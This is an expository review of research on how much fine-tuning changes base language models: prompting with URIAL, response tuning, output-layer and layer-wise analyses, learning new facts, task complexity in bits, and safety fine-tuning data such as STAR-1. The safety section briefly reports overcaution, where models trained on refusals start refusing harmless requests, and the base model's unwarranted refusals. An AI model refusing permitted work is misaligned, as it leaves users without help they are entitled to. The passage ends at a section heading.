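If a base model mainly needs the right opening, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three fixed examples. The first is about renewable energy, the second is about a detective questioning a suspect, and the third declines a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money. The responses imitate ChatGPT's style, with a greeting, a list where one suits the question, and a friendly ending.

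GPT-4 rated the helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement of answers to 800 ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average of all six ratings.

| Base model | Bare question-and-answer template | With URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
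| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when the prompt had plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, so the style of the prompt mattered much more than the mere presence of examples. Answer length may explain part of the difference, because the model's answers averaged 87 words with the plain examples and 200 with URIAL. Human judges compared the Mistral models' answers to 100 requests and judged 71% to be ties. They preferred the URIAL answer on 20% and the fine-tuned model's on 9%.

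Prompting did less well on MT-Bench, a harder test in which each conversation contains two requests. The table gives the average scores out of ten from *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024).

| Base model | URIAL, first / second answer | Developer's fine-tuned version, first / second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
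| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 5.55 | 8.06 / 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 4.65 | 8.29 / 7.42 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

The prompted models fell furthest behind the fine-tuned ones on the second answer in a conversation. URIAL's examples each contain only one exchange. When the researchers added a second turn to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score for second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the fine-tuned version's 7.73. LIMA had a similar weakness until its developers added thirty dialogues to its training data.

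The fine-tuned versions in the table had far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 carefully generated requests and responses. For first answers, the two methods were about equally good with Mistral-7B up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Prompting gained little beyond about 30 examples with either model.

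With more examples, the fine-tuned model's second answers in a conversation improved, while the prompted model's got worse and eventually fell below those of the base model given no examples. All the examples were single exchanges, so the fine-tuned model had learned something that carried over to longer conversations. The prompted model seems to have copied the pattern of the examples too closely.

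URIAL succeeded partly because the researchers always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 for first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At more random settings, the base model did much worse, while the fine-tuned version scored about the same. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes alignment training as sharply concentrating probability on fewer continuations early in a response, which would explain this stability. A base model's most likely answer may already be sensible, but fine-tuning makes the alternatives sensible too.

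### Training without the requests

Fine-tuning on pairs of requests and responses could teach a model how the two relate, or only what responses look like. Kung and Peng had already found signs of the second in experiments with misleading examples. They also reduced each task definition to a list of the allowed outputs, and the trained model did about as well as it did with the full definition.

Hewitt and colleagues went further and removed the requests altogether. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses, with an empty text in place of each request. This method, response tuning, minimises

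`−log p(response | empty text)`

Response tuning trains a model on responses without the requests they answer. After a correction for length, a judge preferred the response-tuned model's answers to those of a model trained on the full pairs in 43.3% of comparisons. The base model won 2.4% of its comparisons with the model trained on pairs. The result was similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, with response tuning winning 43.7%. Fewer than 10% of the responses in LIMA, the training dataset, begin by restating the request, and removing these restatements with an approximate method made almost no difference.

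A base model must therefore already connect requests with suitable responses. One test of this used random pairs of requests and measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to the response for the other request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 77.4% after it, compared with 50% by chance. The base model fails to answer because it assigns a higher probability to some other continuation, such as a further question, than to either response. Raising the probability of responses in general is enough to make the model produce the right one.

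Zhao and colleagues found much the same with prompts. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.94 when the prompt contained only the responses from URIAL's three examples, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with the complete examples. Pairing the responses with the wrong requests lowered the score to 5.04, below the base model's 6.52 with no examples. But with six examples, the complete pairs were clearly better than the responses alone (7.43 against 7.02), so the requests do help somewhat.

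Even the training responses don't have to resemble an assistant's. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned both base models on one narrow task at a time, then used varied requests to compare the resulting models with models trained on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
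| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Except for those trained on chess, these models answered ordinary questions normally, with small traces of their training. The maths model often ended answers to unrelated questions with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did. The chess models nearly always wrote out a game, even when the user had asked how the US states got their names. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways that the model learns to give nearly all its probability to an opening move, which leaves almost no chance of it starting an answer instead.

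In a final experiment, the researchers trained nothing and instead multiplied the base model's probabilities by those from three handwritten rules:

`p(next token) ∝ p_base(next token) × p_rules(next token)`

One rule gradually raised the probability of ending the answer. Another changed the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. For example, it lowered those of "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use to start unwarranted refusals. The last rule penalised any token already in the answer. The three rules together raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Without the rule for ending the answer, the win rate fell to 10.4%, the largest drop from removing any one rule.

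Much of the difference between a base model and a basic assistant therefore seems to be that the base model repeats itself and fails to stop when it should. Models that used these shortcuts still lost about three in four comparisons to a model trained on only a thousand examples, and the researchers judged only one of their three sample answers from the rule-based model to be really good. Response tuning came much closer, so the style and content of good responses are worth teaching. However, these results are all judged win rates, which are weak evidence of correctness. A developer who trains a base model for one narrow task may get a general assistant without intending to, and should test it as one.

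### Adjusting only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measures how much of the change a single layer can reproduce. In a language model, a long series of layers turns the text into a hidden state h. The output layer, a matrix W, then converts h into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze everything in a Llama-2 base model and trained only a correction ΔW to the last step:

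`scores = (W + ΔW) h`

The researchers chose the correction ΔW to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama-2-Chat. The correction can change which words are most likely, but the model processes the text exactly as before. They call whatever the corrected model can recover "superficial knowledge."

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | TruthfulQA, true and informative answers |
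|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6% | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4% | 71% |

The new output layer recovered 53% of the improvement in mathematics for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. It recovered nearly all of the improvement in truthfulness for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one. It matched the chat models on tests of toxic and harmful responses.

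A GSM8K question shows what the new output layer can and cannot do. The task is to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added up the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated the item costs as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model set out the same steps and gave the right total, $694. At the first digit of that total, the base model would still have given 8 a higher probability than the chat model's 6. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this digit would count as one differing token, the same as a "However".

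The example also shows why style and ability are hard to separate. Writing out the steps is a change of style, but it splits a problem the model gets wrong into smaller ones it mostly gets right. This can raise accuracy considerably without adding any mathematical knowledge.

The differences were again largest in about the first ten tokens, where the new output layer removed nearly all of them. The differences later in the answer were smaller but harder for the new layer to remove, so they probably depend on how the model processes the text.

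"Superficial" here describes the location of a change rather than its size. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million parameters, so changes confined to it can still be detailed. Other researchers measure superficiality by the length of the program needed to produce the new behaviour. Llama-2-Chat had also been through reinforcement learning, so the part that the output layer cannot recover may not be due to instruction fine-tuning.

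### Changes from layer to layer

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* by studying models with only supervised training. They compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions of each model the same texts and measured how similar the two versions' hidden states were at each layer, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. In the largest model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average hidden state also moved much further in the last five layers than in earlier ones, and the parameters changed most in the layers near the output.

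This fits a shallow change, although the measurements make the change look somewhat shallower than it is. Small changes in early layers can add up by the output, and hidden states are much larger in the last layers, so the same relative change looks bigger there.

Fine-tuning worked best when it was limited to the middle layers, which are not the layers that change most. The experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The model solved 28% of GSM8K problems with matrices in every layer and 37.5% with matrices only in the middle layers. Training only the top fifth or the bottom fifth of the layers gave worse results. The advantage of the middle layers appeared in OLMo 2 models of three sizes and in Mistral-7B.

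The researchers conclude that training the top layers tends to overwrite what the model already knew, while the middle layers can combine new information with old. The experiment supports the practical advice better than the explanation, because it measured accuracy in mathematics, not what the model had forgotten. Like the output-layer results, it suggests that mathematics benefits from changes well below the layer that produces the words.

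### Learning new facts

Instruction data often contains facts that the base model does not know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effect of such facts using short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded an organisation. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, each question with ten different prompts, and took the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

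The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed this peak accuracy. After 50 epochs the model reproduced every training answer, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen, and it fell further when the training set contained more unknown facts.

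A simple equation describes the pattern well (R² of 0.86):

`accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U`

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned to reproduce. If half the training facts are known and the model has learned only those, the predicted accuracy is 40.6%. If it also learns the unknown half, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

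Training on unknown facts also weakened the model's recall of facts it had known securely. After training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had always got right before if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. After training on securely known facts, the figure stayed above 98%. The best training set overall consisted of facts that the base model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. The model apparently had less to gain from training on what it already did reliably, as with responses that fit a student model too closely.

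A model may not learn some of the examples it is fine-tuned on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned models until the loss stopped improving and then tested them on their own training data. They turned each response into a multiple-choice question with invented wrong options and asked each question five times. Averaged over ten datasets, the models never chose the right option for 15.3% of the examples. The paper attributes such failures to missing background knowledge, conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, contradictions within the training data, later examples overwriting earlier ones, and too little practice with rare patterns.

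The share is uncertain. With four options, a model guessing at random would get at least one of five attempts right about three times in four, so the test misses many examples that the model has not learned. It may also count as unlearned some examples that the model has learned, because the model was trained to write the response rather than pick a letter. And since PaLM 2-S eventually reproduced all its training answers, more passes might have fixed many of the failures while causing more false answers elsewhere.

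Learning new facts can make a model forget old ones, probably mainly because similar names interfere with each other. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested possible causes by teaching models invented facts. When the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, the model began to make mistakes about real cities, and the damage grew with the number of facts. When the names were random strings of letters and digits, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. These results count against two other common explanations, that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows and that new facts use up limited storage, because either would predict similar damage in both cases.

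The researchers also repeated the original experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They trained all the parameters, only the attention layers, or only the feed-forward layers. Attention layers pass information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and appear to store many of the facts.

| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in training | Accuracy on known facts outside training |
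|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | None to learn | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer in the required form but picked up almost no new facts and kept nearly all of its old ones. A model can therefore learn the form of an answer separately from its content, at least for short factual questions. Kaplan and colleagues also taught the model the new facts with little damage by penalizing it when its probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. With the penalty, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it.

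The effect is smaller with ordinary instruction data. Fine-tuning the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered its accuracy on previously known facts from 82.0% to 79.5% and raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 38.8% to 50.5%. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 85.2% and the win rate to 52.3%. Training only the attention layers gave slightly higher accuracy, 86.0%, but a lower win rate, 47.2%.

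## How much information does fine-tuning add?

Researchers testing the superficial alignment hypothesis have defined a superficial change in different ways. Some counted training examples, others counted the parameters that had to change, and others tried to replace training with a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes one measure for all three, the length in bits of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score on a task. A program of about 545 bytes is enough to give a large base model most of the accuracy in school mathematics that the researchers could get from it. However, finding a short program can take a lot of data, and the program can change a model's behaviour considerably.

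### A definition in bits

The paper defines a task by its inputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, such as "How many fruits do three apples and two oranges make?" The answer "five" scores 1 point and a wrong answer scores 0. A program's score is its average over all the problems, which here is its accuracy.

The complexity of task T at score d is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

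`C(T at d) = min length(P), over all programs P that score at least d on T`

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems on its own would have to understand English, plan the steps and calculate the answer, so it would presumably be very long. It can be much shorter if it has free access to the weights of a pretrained model, θ:

`C(T at d | θ) = min length(P), over all programs P that score at least d on T using θ`

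If the model can already solve most of the problems, the program may only need to specify what an answer should look like. The difference C(T at d) − C(T at d | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task at score d.

A model is (b, d)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits brings it to a score of d. For example, a model that reaches 90% on school maths with a 10,000-bit program is (10,000, 90%)-adaptable to school maths. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that relatively short programs can bring pretrained models to relatively high scores on many useful tasks that would be complex without the models.

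The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many inputs and imperfect scores. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so researchers can only measure the lengths of programs they write, each of which is an upper bound on the true complexity.

### Three ways to write a short program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Python and its libraries as part of the machine, so they count only the script and any data or weights it needs. They measure text by how well the model can compress it. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits (the training loss in different units), so a token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit.

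One kind of program contains compressed training data. It uses the model to decompress a batch of examples, trains the model on them, and repeats this with the updated model until it has rebuilt the fine-tuned model. Another kind contains a small set of added weights, trained beforehand with LoRA and counted at 16 bits each. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them. The last kind contains a compressed prompt, which it places before every question. The prompt contains solved examples and, in some programs, a description of the task, as in URIAL.

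All three were tested on the open model SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and on the 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes of Olmo 3, using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among those of medium length, and added weights among the longest, with some variation between models and tasks.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this order. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the smallest ordinary LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 3 million parameters, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each. The entire maths training set, MetaMath, takes about 30 million bits to encode with SmolLM3, even though it has 395,000 examples. That averages about 76 bits per example, as much as nine or ten characters of plain text. MetaMath is an expanded version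 of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, so many of its examples probably contain little that the model cannot predict.

A short program can therefore hold a large dataset. At 76 bits per example, 151 kilobytes would hold about 16,000 examples, sixteen times as many as LIMA contains. The researchers also measure only the length of the finished program and ignore the work of finding it, so a small set of added weights counts as short even if it took the full 395,000 examples to train. For these reasons, a developer can't use program length to decide how much data to collect.

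### What the programs achieved

Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits brought the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, the size of a plain-text message of about 90 words.

Most of those bits are ordinary code. The script takes 3,704 bits in the programs that use prompts and 2,832 in those that train on a subset of the data, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for the mathematical examples. That is very unlikely to be enough information to have taught the model arithmetic. More likely, the examples showed the model that it should work through the problem, how to present the answer and where to stop, all of which a base model often gets wrong.

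Raising the same model's accuracy further, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes. This program is about 275 times as long as the first one, and with it the model solves six more problems in every hundred. The researchers compare its size to that of one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

Small programs also improved performance on the other two tasks. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs only slightly longer than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes).

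Vergara-Browne and colleagues contrast these sizes with the terabytes of pretraining data, about 24 for Olmo 3 7B. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the pretraining data is uncompressed text about every subject, while each program holds compressed information about a single task. A general assistant has to handle many tasks, and nobody has measured how long a program for all of them would be. The post-training data for the Olmo 3 family is 180 gigabytes, also uncompressed.

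### Before and after post-training

The researchers also measured how program length affects scores at different points in training. With random weights, their best programs for Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval. After pretraining, the best scores were 67.6% and 68.5%, but these required programs of 5 million and 25 million bits. After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the scores. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

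*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* concludes that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. Its lay summary says the results support the intuition that "post-training does not add much new information".

The paper, however, defines the information a model contains about a task as the program length the model saves, so by that definition a model gains information when post-training shortens the program. For Olmo 3 7B at its best pretrained GSM8K score, the gain could be almost 5 million bits. That is tiny compared with pretraining, but far more than the 4,358-bit program would suggest. The measure also can't show whether post-training brought out an ability or taught it, because an ability that is present but hard to reach can require a long program, just as a missing one can.

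Another weakness of the comparison is that the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. They repeated the comparison with translation and with e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they do not discuss the results in the text.

Second, the models went through mid-training between the two versions compared. This stage follows the first stage of pretraining and adds more text and practice with long documents. SmolLM3's mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many as the 37.5 billion distinct tokens in its post-training. Some of the improvement credited to post-training may have come from mid-training.

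Third, the most dramatic figure is far too high. The paper reports that SmolLM3, before post-training, needed a program of 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best GSM8K score, which is about the size of a complete new set of weights. But the researchers produced those weights by training on a dataset that compresses to 30 million bits. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training should reach about the same score and be less than a thousandth as long.

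### Replies to earlier critics

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* takes the hypothesis to claim, in part, that a few examples bring a model to its best performance on a task. The paper's power laws count against that claim because they show accuracy continuing to rise with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task can be easy to learn up to one score and very hard to learn beyond it, so they include the score d in the definition. In their experiments, even the longest programs did not take Olmo 3 32B much beyond 78.4% on GSM8K, and they suggest that going further may require considerably more information.

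The reply accepts the critics' evidence and drops the claim that the evidence refuted. The two sets of results are compatible, since adding examples to a program of the first kind makes it longer and usually raises its score. But the reply does not address the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that reasoning errors kept falling after formatting errors had levelled off. If later examples improve reasoning, they do something that the original hypothesis said alignment training mostly does not do, even if they take very few bits.

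*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counted knowledge as superficial if a model can gain it from a new output layer alone, and found that mathematics needs more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this method on Olmo 3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a model can gain by changing its last layer.

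An output layer is an inefficient way to store a small change, since Llama-2-7B's would take about 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. But the output-layer test concerns where a change lies, not how much information it takes to specify. A short prompt alters the processing in every layer after the first, so a change that takes little information to specify can still affect many layers.

The researchers also respond to BitDelta, a 2024 method that compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter. Its developers took this as evidence that fine-tuning adds little information. But one bit per parameter is still 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, a hundred times the size of the compressed maths data. The training data and a script for repeating the training describe the same change in far fewer bits.

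None of these replies settles what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for b or d because they see no principled way to choose one. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always accept a longer program or a lower score. The measure is more useful for comparing models, tasks and methods than for deciding whether the hypothesis is true.

### How much shorter could the programs be?

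Later and parallel work suggests that many of the reported lengths are far from the minimum. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers, which fixed random matrices spread across the model's layers. The update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits, not counting the code that applies it. With reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83% and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

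Part of that gain probably came from the form of the answers. In another set of experiments in the paper, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, so much of the rise from 76% may reflect how the researchers posed and scored the questions. Harder tests give better evidence. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when reinforcement learning could change all the parameters. The model had been instruction-tuned before this training, so the result belongs with those for post-trained models, for which short programs were already enough.

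Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that fine-tuning only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for models that had only been pretrained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes.

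Counting 16 bits per parameter overstates how much information the weights store. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA weights on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. The weights stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter. A more efficient encoding might therefore make the programs with added weights five to eight times shorter.

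Those weights also store some information that is irrelevant to the task. When Tan and colleagues trained the same LoRA to add three-digit numbers, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. In a separate test with two-digit secrets hidden in the training answers, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret information and reinforcement learning stored none. A fine-tuning update can therefore contain much more information than the model needs to improve its score.

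Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining a little training data with a few learned weights that set how strongly each batch would change the model. This brought no clear improvement, and they could not tell whether their programs were already close to the minimum length or the method was poor.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

A different measure may help to separate the two cases that program length confuses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps with new examples:

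`EDL = total loss on n examples, each scored before the model trains on it − n × average loss of the final model on new examples`

Suppose it takes 20,000 bits to encode 1,000 training answers, each encoded before the model trains on it, and the trained model needs 15 bits to encode each new answer. The excess description length (EDL) is 20,000 − (1,000 × 15) = 5,000 bits. If the training answers are random, nothing the model learns from them helps it predict new answers, so the EDL is about zero, even though a program that stored all the training answers would be long.

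The measure also shows why one example can have a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example can show it which kind of reply the user wants, and it can then answer every other sum the same way. When the model is learning a new ability with many parts, however, each additional example can be worth more than the one before until the training data covers enough of the parts.

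Donoway and colleagues illustrate these patterns with simplified mathematical models. They warn that learning an answer format produces an early burst of information that researchers could mistake for a new ability, and they recommend scoring only the answer. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes requires only a single example. Researchers can therefore study how the information grows with the data without agreeing on a maximum program length.

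### Small updates with large effects

A very short program can change every answer a model gives. One line of code that reverses yes-or-no answers adds only a few bytes, but it makes every correct answer wrong.

Fine-tuning can change how well a model's answers reflect information already in its internal states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by people or AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could tell the two kinds of text apart well, but the models themselves could not when they answered, and they often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. On average, post-training made the answers worse. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected several base models whose internal states already held the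 right answer.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data and left the rest unchanged. These two-way labels contain at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, not counting the texts. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages reversed. The classifiers' results on the texts changed little, so the model still represented the texts much as before and mainly used that information differently. A developer would not have foreseen the reversal from the number of labels or the small change inside the model.

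## How many examples does safety behaviour need, and how deep does it go?

A safe assistant refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. A few hundred to a thousand examples can teach a model to refuse most openly harmful requests, but the model often starts refusing harmless ones too. The training may also change little beyond the first few words of a response. Models that learn to reason about a request before answering seem to change more deeply, but the evidence is recent and partly indirect.

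### How many refusals a model needs

LIMA, whose training examples included thirteen refusals, responded safely to 80% of Zhou and colleagues' 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, for example, but did worse when the malicious intent was only implied. Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate, since six safe responses are consistent with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for a version trained without the refusals, so nobody knows how much those examples contributed.

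In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, varying the number added from 100 to 2,000. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5-Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe responses, and checked the responses by hand. Most of the responses were refusals.

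Without safety examples, LLaMA-7B responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples lowered its harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B, a model from another developer, showed similar patterns. The added examples did not make the model less helpful. Its win rate on part of AlpacaEval was 30.2% without safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

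The wording of the training requests also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. In another test, even the model without safety data usually rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, yet the models could still write in support of such a claim when told to. A model that has learned to refuse one form of request may therefore need examples of other forms. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, so their work does not establish how many examples a model needs to refuse disguised ones.

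The number of safety examples needed may depend on how much other data the model is trained on. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, 500 to 1,000 safety examples made up 2.4% to 4.8% of the training set. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) varied the safety share of its post-training data from 0 to 60%, and the gains levelled off beyond about 5%. At 5%, its standard set of 300,000 conversations would include 15,000 safety examples. The two studies roughly agree on the share but differ greatly in the number of examples. Neither varied the number and the share independently, so they don't show which one matters.

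### A thousand examples for reasoning models

The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's long chains of thought often complied with harmful requests. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with 1,000 examples, following the approach of LIMO and s1.

The researchers collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and wrote a safety policy for each. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from over-represented sources and categories.

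Five epochs of training on this set made every model much safer. The table shows the average share of safe responses on four tests and the average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Safe responses, before / after | Reasoning accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 35.8% / 90.3% | 44.2% / 43.0% |
| Qwen, 7B | 45.4% / 93.3% | 60.4% / 57.4% |
| Llama, 8B | 55.7% / 94.6% | 56.3% / 55.2% |
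| Qwen, 14B | 64.5% / 95.6% | 70.2% / 68.8% |
| Qwen, 32B | 68.4% / 96.1% | 74.8% / 76.1% |

Accuracy fell by about one point on average. Safety improved less in the larger models because they were safer to begin with.

Wang and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning.

| Training data | Safe responses, 1.5B | Safe responses, 7B |
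|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with lower scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

A random thousand examples from SafeChain gave about 85% of the improvement from all 40,000, so volume mattered little here. The choice of examples mattered more. The researchers attribute STAR-1's advantage over SafeChain to reasoning that refers to explicit policies, but the two datasets also contain different requests. Comparing STAR-1's higher- and lower-scoring examples gives better evidence that filtering helped, because both groups came from the same process.

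Training on STAR-1 without its reasoning traces made reasoning models less safe but made three ordinary assistants, which answer directly, safer. The smallest reasoning model's safety rate fell from 90.3% to 54.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter one's fell from 94.6% to 89.5%. The Llama assistant's rate rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. As with other fine-tuning data, the best response to train on depends partly on what the model already does.

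### Harmless requests that look harmful

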